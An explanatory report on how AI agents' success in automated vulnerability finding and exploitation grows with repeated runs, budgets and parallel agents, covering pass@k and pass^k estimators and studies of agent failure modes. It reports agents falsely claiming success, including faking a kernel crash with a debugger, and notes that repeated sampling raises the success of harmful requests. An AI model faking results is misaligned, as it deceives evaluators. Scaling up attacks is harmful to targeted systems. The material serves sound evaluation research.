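# Repeated attempts by AI agents in automated security exploitation: how success grows with runs, budget and parallel agents

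## Runs, retries and how success is counted

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools and chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. Researchers and AI companies test how often such agents find a flaw in vulnerable software, or turn a flaw into a working attack. Most attempts on hard targets fail, but the agent can try a different action after a failure, and its operator can restart it from scratch or run hundreds of copies in parallel. A success rate of 25% therefore means little unless we know how many attempts it is based on, how long each one lasted, and what the testers counted as success.

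### The agent loop

The model reads a description of the task and chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a program. A tool executes the action and returns the output as text. The model adds that text to its record of the attempt and chooses the next action. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The agent starts in an isolated environment that holds a program and its source code. It reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, and repeats this as often as needed. It then either reports a bug, with a demonstration, or reports that there is none.

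A run is one complete attempt, from a fresh start until the agent succeeds, gives up or uses up its budget. The agent's developer decides whether it can give up. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) removed the "give up" tool from the agent they tested so that it would work on each task for longer.

Testers can limit a run by time, money, number of steps or tokens, which are the word fragments a model reads and writes. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) allow 300 turns, where a turn is one round of model thinking plus one tool call. They argue that a cap on money penalises models with expensive providers, and that a cap on time penalises models whose provider happens to be slow that day. As evidence they cite *ExploitGym*, in which Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave every model two hours and saw a roughly eightfold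 spread in the number of steps. This evidence is weak because much of the gap comes from a model that quit early. Claude Opus 4.7, at the low end, averaged 54 model calls per task against 444 for GPT-5.4, and stopped after about 14 minutes on average. A turn cap can also be uneven, since a model can think for one line or for many pages before each tool call, so the same number of turns can involve very different amounts of computation.

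### A retry is not a new run

Wei and colleagues describe the process as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent acts, sees the result and acts again, for up to 20 rounds by default. A retry is another action in this loop after an earlier one has failed, so the agent still has a record of the failure and can learn from it. The outer loop clears the agent's memory and starts a new run, in which the agent knows nothing about earlier failures.

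If an agent submits forty inputs that do nothing and then a forty-first that crashes the program, all in one session, the testers record one run and one success. The success rate does not count the forty failed inputs. Many benchmarks are designed this way. In *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), for instance, the agent submits a candidate input, gets back the program's output, and uses it to refine the input.

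The distinction also matters for the calculations below, which assume that runs are independent. Each retry within a run depends on what came before, so retries don't meet that assumption. Wei and colleagues also tried an intermediate method, in which the model rewrites the task prompt after each failed run, using the record of that failure. The runs are then no longer independent and the standard formula doesn't apply, so the researchers counted the share of tasks that the agent had solved by the k-th round.

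Each new run needs a target in its original state. Testers can copy a program file on a local machine as often as they like, and ExploitGym lets the agent request a reset to a clean state. Testers can't copy or reset a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords, and Wei and colleagues set the number of runs to one for such targets.

### Finding, reproducing and exploiting

"The agent hacked the program" can describe at least three different achievements. Finding a flaw means discovering one that nobody pointed out to the agent. Reproducing a flaw means starting from a description of a known one and building an input that triggers it, called a proof of concept. Exploiting a flaw means going on to do damage with it. Wang, Schiller and colleagues define exploitation as turning a vulnerability into a concrete security impact, such as reading files without permission or running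 code on the victim's machine. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a proof of concept shows that a bug is reproducible or reachable, but leaves open whether an attacker could use it to cause harm.

Benchmarks differ in whether they measure finding, reproducing or exploiting a flaw, and some measure more than one. CyberGym contains 1,507 historical flaws from open-source projects. At level 0, the agent gets only the source code and has to find a flaw. At level 1, the main setting, it also gets a text description of the flaw and has to reproduce it. Levels 2 and 3 add further help, such as the location of the crash and the eventual patch. No level requires the agent to exploit anything. *AgentXploit* (2026), a benchmark of 72 flaws in software for AI agents, has an analysis-only mode and an exploit-only mode in addition to the full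 task. In exploit-only mode, the agent starts with a correct description of the flaw. If an agent succeeds in this mode but fails the full task, the obstacle was probably finding the flaw.

A model can be much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks in early 2026. The company then ran the same model several hundred times to write exploits for the bugs it had submitted. Two cases produced working exploits, both in a test environment without some of the browser's normal defences. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts flaws found in a search through thousands of files and the second counts successes among runs. The gap can also close quickly. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the exploit test with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, they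 counted 181 working exploits. A result for one of the three tasks is therefore poor evidence about the others, and it may not hold for the next model.

### What counts as success

A verifier is the check that decides whether a run has succeeded. Security tasks have unusually good verifiers. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a format popularised by security competitions, the organisers hide a secret string (the flag) where only a successful attack can reach it. An agent that submits the right string has therefore almost certainly carried out the attack. A cyber range is a larger exercise on a simulated network, where an attack takes many dependent steps and the verifier may record how far the agent got.

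To check whether an agent has reproduced a vulnerability, CyberGym runs the agent's input on the program before and after the patch, and accepts the input if it crashes the old version but not the patched one. This check is good but imperfect because an accepted crash may come from a different defect than the intended one, as *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) points out.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

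Let p be the per-run success rate, the probability that a single run on a given target succeeds. Three measures build on it:

- pass@1 is the average of p over all the tasks in a benchmark.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, averaged over tasks.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed, again averaged over tasks.

If the runs are independent and p is known exactly, then for a single task pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The two metrics are equal when k = 1.

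Nobody knows p exactly, though. Testers perform n runs on a task, count c successes, and have to estimate from that. The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who needed it to score a program-writing model:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs that all failed. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random include no success, so one minus the fraction is the chance that they include at least one.

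Wei and colleagues used 12 runs for each task. If 3 of the 12 runs on a task succeed, there are 495 ways to pick four runs from the twelve and 126 ways to pick four from the nine failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 0.745. Putting 3/12 in place of p in the simpler formula understates this, giving 1 − 0.75^4, or about 0.684.

| k | pass@k, standard estimator | pass@k, shortcut | pass^k, standard estimator |
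|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.438 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.618 | 0.578 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.745 | 0.684 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues warn that the shortcut is biased. For a single task, its estimates are too low on average, because it in effect draws from the twelve runs with replacement and can count the same failure more than once. For example, suppose the true p is exactly 0.25, so the true pass@4 is 0.684. If many teams each did twelve runs, their success counts would vary. Averaged over all the teams, the shortcut would give about 0.632, while the standard estimator would give the correct value of 0.684.

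The pass@k estimate is right on average, but one more or one fewer success can change it a lot. If two of the twelve runs succeed instead of three, the estimate of pass@4 falls to 0.576, and if four succeed, it rises to 0.859. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the formula should be used only when the runs are independent and n is reasonably large compared with k. The second condition is easy to neglect. If a tester reports pass@10 from twelve runs, a task with one success scores 0.83, and a task with three scores 1. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per task and calculated pass@k only up to k = 100.

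Pass@k also has to be estimated for each task before averaging across tasks. Imagine a benchmark of two tasks, one that the agent always solves and one that it never solves. Its pass@1 and pass@4 are both 0.5, because more runs help with neither task. Putting the average of 0.5 into the simple formula would instead give a pass@4 of 0.94. How fast pass@k grows with k depends heavily on this mix of easy and hopeless tasks.

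### Why the same runs look strong and weak

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, where a company cares whether the agent handles the same request properly every time. With c successes in n runs, the estimator is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. For three successes in twelve runs, pass^2 is 3/66, or about 0.045. The same twelve runs therefore give an estimated 75% chance of at least one success in four tries, but only a 5% chance of succeeding twice in a row. Increasing the number of tries can only raise the first measure and lower the second.

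Current models show the same split between solving a task once and solving it every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, the best result of any model tested, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%. Even that figure is probably too high, because it was estimated with p^k, which is biased upwards for this measure. For GPT-5.2, the same estimate gives 11.75%, but the model solved only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) in all 20 runs.

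The right measure depends on the consequences of a failed run. An attacker with a resettable target and a good verifier can discard every failure and keep the run that worked, so pass@k is the relevant number. Without the verifier, the success rate can be much lower. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem and used tests to pick out a correct one, their best model solved 77.5% of the problems. When they instead chose the program the model rated most probable, without using the tests, it solved 44.5%. In security, the attacker usually has such tests. Carlini and colleagues found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD over about a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

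*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents resist attacks on themselves. An agent passes if it meets every security requirement in the scenario, and pass^k is the chance that it does so in all k attempts. If one attack on a scenario succeeds with probability p, pass^k is (1 − p)^k, or one minus the attacker's pass@k.

Reliability can still matter to an attacker once an exploit is finished. Cheng and colleagues note that whoever uses the exploit may get only one attempt at the real target, which is why buyers of exploits care about stability. A hundred failed runs in the laboratory may use only computing time, but an exploit that works one time in four could fail in that single attempt.

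## What an agent does after an action fails

After an action fails, an agent can repeat it, vary a detail, change method, return to reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), falsely claim success, or stop. Except for the false claim, whether each choice is sensible depends on why the action failed.

Exact repetition is the easiest response to count. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes from several countries ran two unnamed open models on CTF tasks. Model E called the same tool with the same arguments at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its runs, and Model F did so in 12.4%. Seah and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent is stuck. That is probably right for many runs, since an automated reading of the transcripts found much more repetition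 on hard tasks. But in the example they print, the agent tells a program three times to head north, apparently in a text-based game, where that could be a good move. Repetition can also make sense for a race condition, a flaw that appears only when two operations overlap in time, because the same input may fail several times before it works.

Small variations work well when the agent can learn from each failure. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, along with the patch that had fixed each one. The agents had to reproduce the flaws but didn't have to exploit them. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max reproduced 56 of the 100 in a first round of runs. Its successful runs took 4.9 versions of the proof of concept on average, and only six succeeded with the first version. The average over all 100 runs was 7.4 versions, which implies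 between ten and eleven in the failed ones.

When failures carry little information, the same behaviour wastes the budget. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of PentestGPT, a framework for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). In one run of the older version, using the open model Kimi K2.5, the agent found a file whose name was the password it needed. It tried the file's contents as the password instead, then spent about ten rounds guessing logins. Lovelace and colleagues call this fixation, which they define as repeatedly varying a tactic, such as by trying a new username or word list, without changing the broader approach.

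Pu and colleagues describe an agent that did change its approach. Its first program sent the kernel a malformed message, so the agent switched to a standard utility that built the message correctly, and this triggered the flaw. When the researchers repeated the test without the utility, the agent went back to the kernel's source code, found its mistake and corrected the program. This return to reconnaissance produced something new, whereas in another of the Kimi runs the agent re-examined a recording of network traffic as if it had never seen it.

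Agents also wrongly claim success. In four of Pu and colleagues' cases, the agent produced a fake crash by using a debugger to alter the running kernel. The researchers counted these cases as failures. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes a less blatant error, in which agents moved on to the next stage of an attack with only weak or partial evidence that the previous one had worked.

Finally, the agent can stop. Model F abandoned about 40% of its failed runs in the joint exercise, and Model E fewer than 10%. Stopping at least saves money when the environment is broken. One task failed in all ten runs for both models, and in the case the testers examined, the agent could not download a file in the isolated environment. A keyword search found signs of such technical faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Seah and colleagues think stronger models could still have solved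 these tasks another way.

### How history and temperature shape the choice

A language model has no memory between steps, so before each step the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) sends it the text of the run so far. This text has a maximum length, and security tools produce a lot of output, so in a long run the harness has to drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. If this removes a password or the result of an earlier test, the agent may repeat the work that produced it.

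*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) covers 195 penetration-testing trials with early models. Lost session context was the most frequent cause of failure, with 74 cases. For *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), two researchers independently classified 200 failed runs from five systems. Forgetting was still a recurring problem. Agents found credentials during reconnaissance but no longer had them when the attack began. About as often, an agent committed too early to one line of attack and missed an easier one, which a longer memory would not obviously prevent.

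Keeping the whole history can also lead an agent to repeat itself. A language model produces a likely continuation of the text it receives, so if that text contains the same action several times, the model may produce it again. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests this outside security by taking runs in which an agent had already repeated a useless action, in some cases six times, and checking whether it would do so once more. Agents often did. Some changed course, but their written reasoning showed no sign that they had noticed the loop.

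Other loops have more to do with the harness than the model. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) attributes 68% of looping and premature stopping in penetration-testing agents to instructions without an explicit stop condition, 22% to components that did not share information, and only 10% to the model's preference for familiar, "safe" steps. Some harnesses have endless loops in their own code, such as one that asks the model for a new plan until it gets one in the right format. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) confirmed 68 such faults in a scan of 6,549 agent projects. At most about 1% of the projects therefore had a confirmed fault, although the scanner may have missed others.

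Lovelace and colleagues tested whether forgetting causes the repetition by giving both versions of PentestGPT a written record of everything the agent had already examined. The record didn't help. In the older version, which they tested this way on only one easy machine, it nearly tripled the reasoning time per round, from 99 to 287 seconds, because the model had to write the notes itself. The newer version solved every target with or without the record, but the researchers point out that this was hardly a fair test of memory, because that version never repeated a task.

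The operator can also change the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks something other than the most probable next word. At a low temperature, an agent in the same situation tends to do the same thing again. A higher temperature breaks up the repetition, but it doesn't make the new ideas good. When Seah and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, the number of distinct tool calls Model E made per run rose by 142%, while its average score fell by 39%. Most of the decline came above 0.85. Part of the extra variety may be a result of failure, since failed runs contained 133 messages on average against 28 for successful ones, and an agent that keeps failing has more time to try different things. Model F reacted much less, probably because its other settings already excluded unlikely words. (The summary of findings at the end of that report swaps the two models,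 but the detailed results are consistent.)

### Erdem's 400 runs

Most studies of attacking agents run each model between one and ten times per target, which is too few to see how its failures are distributed. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against the same practice machine. The machine had three weak services: a web shop with a database-injection flaw, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server, open to anyone, that held a file of credentials. The flaws were deliberately easy and of well-known types. The prompt described the task as an authorised security test, named suitable tools, and listed the phases of the attack in order. Each run lasted at most 25 steps, and at each step the model wrote its reasoning, a command and its own label for the current phase.

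Erdem counted a run as a complete success if the agent exploited all three services. With 100 runs per model, a success rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 percentage points.

| Model | Complete success | Claimed completion too early | Quit within three steps | Ran out of steps | Cut short by provider errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
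| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 21 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 14B | 25 | 52 | 20 | 3 | 0 |

The models failed in different ways. Qwen, a small open model that Erdem ran locally, usually stopped too soon. In 51 of its 52 premature completions, it declared the attack finished after exploiting one or two services, most often the file server. GPT-4o-mini often continued after it had finished. It reached the step limit in 72 runs, and in 49 of these it had already exploited everything. It exploited at least one service in all 100 runs. Gemini Flash-Lite rarely failed, but in eight runs it gave up right after its first scan suggested that the machine was switched off. The machine was on but didn't respond to the type of message that such scans send first, so a different scan would have found it.

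Claude's 39 failures were largely due to Anthropic's servers, which were overloaded that night and returned errors for 91 of the 1,135 requests. The harness did not retry after these errors, and it ended the run if one occurred after the first two steps. Every Claude run that was not cut short this way succeeded completely. In an earlier draft, Erdem had classified the errors as safety refusals and reported a refusal rate of 42%. In the full logs, no refusal by any of the four models persisted after the harness repeated that the test was authorised.

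Erdem also measured how much the runs differed from each other and how the agents dealt with errors:

| Model | Complete success | Distinct phase sequences | Average steps | Self-correction rate | Runs reusing found credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | 16.2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 | 11.4 | 0.61 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | 24.0 | 0.97 | 49 |
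| Qwen2.5-coder 14B | 25 | 69 | 11.8 | 0.92 | 57 |

A phase sequence is the order in which a run went through stages such as reconnaissance and the attacks on the three services. GPT-4o-mini produced 98 different sequences in 100 runs and Gemini only 48, but Gemini succeeded far more often. Qwen was also more varied than Gemini and did worst. So the more varied models did not succeed more often on this target. This isn't very surprising, because the prompt already gave a working route. Gemini mostly followed it, starting with the web shop in 90 runs, while GPT-4o-mini went to the file server first in 82. The number of different sequences also partly reflects run length, since longer runs have more room to differ. Variety might help much more on a target where nobody knows the route.

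The self-correction rate is a loose measure of how an agent responds to failure. It is the share of errors after which the agent issued a new command in the next step, whether or not that command worked any better. The errors are mainly commands that timed out or that the harness blocked, and an ordinary failure, such as a wrong password, doesn't count. Gemini could therefore get a perfect score even though in eight runs it gave up after one misleading scan. Erdem argues that self-correction explains Gemini's high success rate, but GPT-4o-mini and Qwen also had high self-correction rates, 0.97 and 0.92, and succeeded in only 56 and 25 runs. The server errors also partly explain Claude's rate of 0.61.

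In 57 runs, Qwen took the login details it had found on the file server and tried them on the remote login. GPT-4o-mini did this in 49 runs, and Claude and Gemini never did. Nothing in the prompt suggested it. Of the explanations Erdem mentions, the order of attack fits better than the length of the history. Qwen and GPT-4o-mini usually opened the file server first, so they already had a password when they reached the remote login. Claude and Gemini attacked the remote login by guessing before they had seen the login details, and once they were in, they didn't need them. Erdem suggests that the length of the history may be responsible because Qwen received the full record of its run, while the commercial models received only the first messages and about the last five exchanges. But GPT-4o-mini reused credentials with the same short history as Claude and Gemini.

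### What the 400 runs can support

The study is good evidence that one model can succeed and fail on the same easy target, and that models differ in how they fail. It is much weaker evidence of what agents do after a failure if left alone, because the harness intervened. It prompted the model to stop repeating itself when three responses in a row began with the same 200 characters, and to move on when it stayed in the same attack phase for three steps. None of the 400 runs falls into Erdem's category for runs stuck in a loop, but because the harness breaks loops, this doesn't show how often the models would have looped without it.

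Claude's 28 distinct sequences can't be compared with the other models' figures, and Erdem doesn't compare them. The server errors made Claude's runs less varied, since 32 of the cut-off runs were nearly identical. Claude also ran at the default temperature of 1.0, which should have made its runs more varied. Erdem meant to run all the models at 0.3 but forgot to set it for Claude.

The 100 runs were also not fully independent. Claude exploited the web shop in 84% of its first fifty runs and 54% of its last fifty, as the server errors became more frequent, so a single per-run success rate doesn't describe either half. Erdem set up the target machine only twice and used each copy for about 200 runs, so most runs didn't start with a fresh target. The tool that most agents used against the web shop kept its results on disk, so 398 of the 400 runs started with a store of earlier findings. Erdem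 estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds in one step. The effect could be larger, because a run on the web shop counted as a success if this same tool reported a flaw, and a stored result may make such a report easier to get.

These failure rates are a poor guide to how often the best models of 2026 fail. Erdem calls the three commercial models "frontier", but Flash-Lite and 4o-mini are small, cheap versions, and Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025.

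### Do stronger models still loop and give up?

Newer models seem to repeat themselves less, but they still give up early and get stuck. The evidence is patchy because no study has measured looping the same way across several generations of models with the same harness.

Models from late 2025 still got stuck in loops. *Autonomous Adversary* reports long series of retries that differed only superficially and failed in the same way. It also reports stalls that used a lot of time and tokens in runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One Sonnet run used 29 minutes and 133,000 tokens on a single search for credentials that kept timing out. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) analyzed 900 runs on tasks outside security and found loops and erratic recovery from errors.

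In a comparison by Lovelace and colleagues, a newer system appeared to do much better than an older one, but the two differed in harness as well as model. The older system, with Kimi K2.5, failed in all three of its runs on two practice machines, and the researchers found fixation in each. The newer system, with Claude Opus 4.8, solved both machines without stalling in every run the researchers counted. They excluded runs that reached the budget limit while still making progress, which makes a perfect record easier to achieve. Solutions to both machines are also available online, so the models may have seen them in training.

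Claude Opus 5 then failed all three runs on a longer target, a machine called Enigma. The agent's planner did not see the full history, only a summary of the open tasks, the last few completed ones and some recent observations. Even so, it never set the same task twice. It kept dividing the same two services into smaller questions until it had used all 60 of its decisions. In each run, 24 to 26 tasks were to list what was there and 27 to 32 were to test something. Two runs never attempted exploitation, and the third made four attempts, none of which gained access. A detector for identical actions would not have noticed that these runs were stuck.

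Agents also still give up early. Pu and colleagues allowed ten hours per run, set no limit on cost, and told the agent to keep going until it had reproduced the flaw. But the failed runs with GPT-5.1 Codex Max lasted only 29 minutes on average, and the longest took 71 minutes. Claude Opus 4.7 likewise stopped long before its time limit in ExploitGym. It's hard to say how many more runs would succeed if agents kept going, since an agent that has run out of ideas may gain nothing from nine more hours.

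A wrong idea at the start may be the harder problem for these models. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) finds that many agents begin a CTF task well, then fail when they have to adapt to unexpected output. Pu and colleagues examined 13 kernel flaws that their agents never reproduced in any setting. Eight of the failures came from an incorrect or incomplete analysis of the flaw, two from race conditions with very little time to hit, and three from the test environment. In one of the eight, the patch description mentioned one type of object in kernel memory, but the damage occurred in another, and the agents in every setting targeted the type in the description. A debugger helped little because the agents mostly used it to confirm their existing analysis, and removing it lowered the success rate by at most one percentage point.

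A new run can sometimes avoid such a mistake. One kernel flaw could be triggered only if the system used a particular encryption component, and nearly all the agents missed this because they read only the surrounding definitions. The only successful run used a simplified prompt, which did slightly worse on average than the full one. Nothing in that prompt pointed to the encryption code, so the agent may have looked there by chance.

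## How the chance of success grows with independent runs

If an agent finds the right approach in only some runs, an operator can keep starting new runs until one succeeds. For a single target, the per-run success rate p determines the expected number of runs. No single rate describes a set of targets, because agents exploit the easy ones quickly, while the rest may take thousands of runs or never be exploited.

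### One target

Suppose every run on a target succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the other runs. One run fails with probability 1 − p, two runs both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

To reach a chosen chance of success q, the operator needs (1 − p)^k to be no more than 1 − q. Taking logarithms gives the number of runs:

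k ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

In tests by the security researcher Sean Heelan, a model found one particular flaw in 8 of 100 runs. At that rate (p = 0.08), 9 independent runs give at least a 50% chance of finding the flaw at least once, and 28 give at least a 90% chance.

| p | Runs for 50% | Runs for 90% | Runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.08 | 9 | 28 | 56 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 230 | 459 |
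| 0.001 | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

For small p, the three columns are close to 0.7/p, 2.3/p and 4.6/p, so a target with a tenth of the p needs about ten times as many runs. Raising the chance of success from 90% to 99% takes about as many further runs as reaching 90% did. A hundred runs at p = 0.01 produce one success on average, but the chance of at least one is only 63%, because some sets of a hundred contain several successes and others contain none.

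Every run has the same chance of succeeding, p, but a later run only matters if all the earlier ones failed. At p = 0.08, the first run adds 8 percentage points to the overall chance of success and the tenth adds 3.8. After 27 failures, the next run still has an 8% chance of succeeding if p really is 0.08. In practice nobody knows p beforehand, and 27 failures are good reason to suspect it is lower.

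### A set of targets

Now take ten targets. Five have p = 0.5, three have p = 0.05, and two have p = 0. The average p is 0.265, so one run on each target solves 26.5% of them on average. As in the earlier example of two tasks, putting this average into the formula badly overestimates the gain from more runs:

| Runs per target | Five targets at 0.5 | Three targets at 0.05 | Two targets at 0 | Mean success | Prediction from a uniform p of 0.265 |
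|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

After ten runs, the agent has almost certainly exploited all five easy targets, so nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the three hard ones. If the targets' success probabilities differ at all, the uniform formula overestimates success for every k above 1. This is because the chance that all k runs fail, (1 − p)^k, is convex in p, so its average across targets is higher than its value at the average p.

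Measured results show the same pattern. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran fairly weak models up to 10,000 times per problem on mathematics and programming benchmarks. They also tested an agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, with each attempt being a complete run with tools. They call the share of problems solved at least once "coverage", which is the same as pass@k. The last column below shows what coverage would have been if every problem had the same p.

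| Model and benchmark | One run | Runs per problem | Measured coverage | Coverage with a uniform p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 5 | 29.6% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 250 | 56% | about 100% |
| Pythia-160M on MATH | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% | about 100% |
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% | about 86% |

Repeated runs still bring very large gains. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, almost never solves competition mathematics problems on the first try, but it eventually produced the right answer to more than half of them. Its average success rate on one run was a poor predictor of how many problems it would eventually solve.

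### Targets that never fall

In the example of ten targets, no number of runs raises the mean success above 0.80, because two of the targets have p = 0 and are never solved. In general, if a share z of the targets has p = 0, pass@k approaches 1 − z as k increases.

Brown and colleagues note that a language model giving every possible text some probability will eventually write a correct answer to any question. But this might take longer than the age of the universe, so a p of one in a trillion is effectively zero. Factors outside the model can also make p zero. The program may not contain the flaw the agent is looking for, the token budget may be too small for any successful attack, or the test environment may lack a file the attack needs. The verifier can also be wrong. In the grade-school mathematics benchmark that Brown and colleagues used, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one problem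 at least once in 10,000 attempts, and the official answer to that problem was incorrect.

Repeated attempts can fail on every problem in a benchmark. All the Pythia models scored zero on the programming benchmark CodeContests, even with 10,000 attempts on each of its 140 problems. Each model therefore failed 1.4 million times in a row, which puts its average chance of success per attempt, p, below about two in a million with 95% confidence. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training.

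Testers of security agents can rarely do this many runs, so they often can't tell whether a target is impossible for the agent or just hard. If p = 0.05, there is a 60% chance that ten runs will all fail, which is the same result they would see if p = 0. Even 30 straight failures only show, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 9.5%.

### The fitted curve

Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve describes most of their results:

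coverage ≈ exp(a·k^(−b))

Coverage is a share between 0 and 1, so its logarithm is negative and a must be negative. For coverage to rise towards 1, k^(−b) must shrink as k grows, so b must be positive. In the revised version of the paper, the exponent is b instead of −b, so b is negative. Wei and colleagues, who cite the curve in their study of security agents, use −b but state that a and b are both typically negative. With those signs, coverage would fall with every additional run. They also describe the rate of improvement as negative, although their measured curves rise. This is evidently a sign error, and it doesn't affect their measurements.

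For Pythia-12B on 128 MATH problems, a later fit to the same data gives a = −4.113 and b = 0.370. The curve predicts coverage of 1.6% for one run, 17% for ten, 47% for a hundred, 73% for a thousand and 87% for ten thousand. Each tenfold increase in k multiplies the exponent by 10^(−0.370), or about 0.43, so halving the exponent always takes about 6.5 times as many runs. This is a much slower gain than on a single target, where a fixed number of additional runs (between eight and nine at p = 0.08) halves the chance that all have failed.

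The curve is an approximation and can be far off at the ends. For Pythia-160M, the fitted curve gives coverage of 0.14% with one run, about half the measured 0.27%, and 61% with 10,000 runs, compared with a measured 57%. Brown and colleagues say the curves are less exact than the known laws for how models improve with more training. The fit was worst on a benchmark of formal proofs, where the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct clearly depart from the curve.

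### Where the power law comes from

A quantity follows a power law in k if multiplying k by ten always divides the quantity by the same factor. The logarithm of coverage follows a power law in the fitted curve, which is odd because the chance of failure on each target falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain how both can be true in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They looked at the Pythia results problem by problem, along with data on 159 harmful requests that other researchers had put to chatbots up to 10,000 times each in varied forms. The chance of failure fell exponentially for each problem or request, and the power law appeared only when they averaged the results.

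Targets differ widely in p, the chance that a single run succeeds, so some take many more runs to exploit than others. After k independent runs, an agent will have exploited most targets with p well above 1/k but not most of those with p well below it. After 100 runs, for example, the chance of at least one success is 99.4% for a target with p = 0.05 but only 9.5% for one with p = 0.001. The unsolved share after k runs is therefore roughly the share of targets with p below 1/k. If that share shrinks by a constant factor each time 1/k drops tenfold, the unsolved share falls as a power law in k.

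We can derive this exactly if p varies between targets according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is

f(p) = p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where α and β are positive numbers that set the shape, and B(α, β) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A small α means that many targets have p close to zero. A target with success rate p remains unsolved after k runs with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected unsolved share U(k) is the average of this over all targets:

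U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k · f(p) dp = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

The integral is easy because the factor (1 − p)^k only raises the exponent of 1 − p, which gives another beta density without its constant. Written with the gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to fractions, the result is

U(k) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)]

The first bracket doesn't depend on k, and for large k the second is very close to k^(−α), so the unsolved share falls as k^(−α). When coverage is close to 1, its negative logarithm is almost equal to the unsolved share, so the b in the fitted curve is the same as α. At low coverage the two quantities differ, so this derivation doesn't justify the curve there.

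Suppose the chance p that a single run solves a target varies across targets, following a beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 1.5. The average p is then 0.25, and the expected share of targets still unsolved is 75% after one run, 34% after ten, 11% after a hundred and 3.6% after a thousand. If every target had p = 0.25, only 5.6% would remain unsolved after ten runs, and practically none after a hundred.

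In the same model, after j runs on a target have all failed, the expected chance that the next run succeeds is α / (α + β + j). In the example, this is 25% at the start, 4.2% after ten failures and 0.5% after a hundred. The chance falls because the failures are evidence that the target is one of the hard ones, not because it has become harder. An operator with many targets will therefore often do better to move on to another target than to continue. Discoveries in fuzzing diminish in a similar way.

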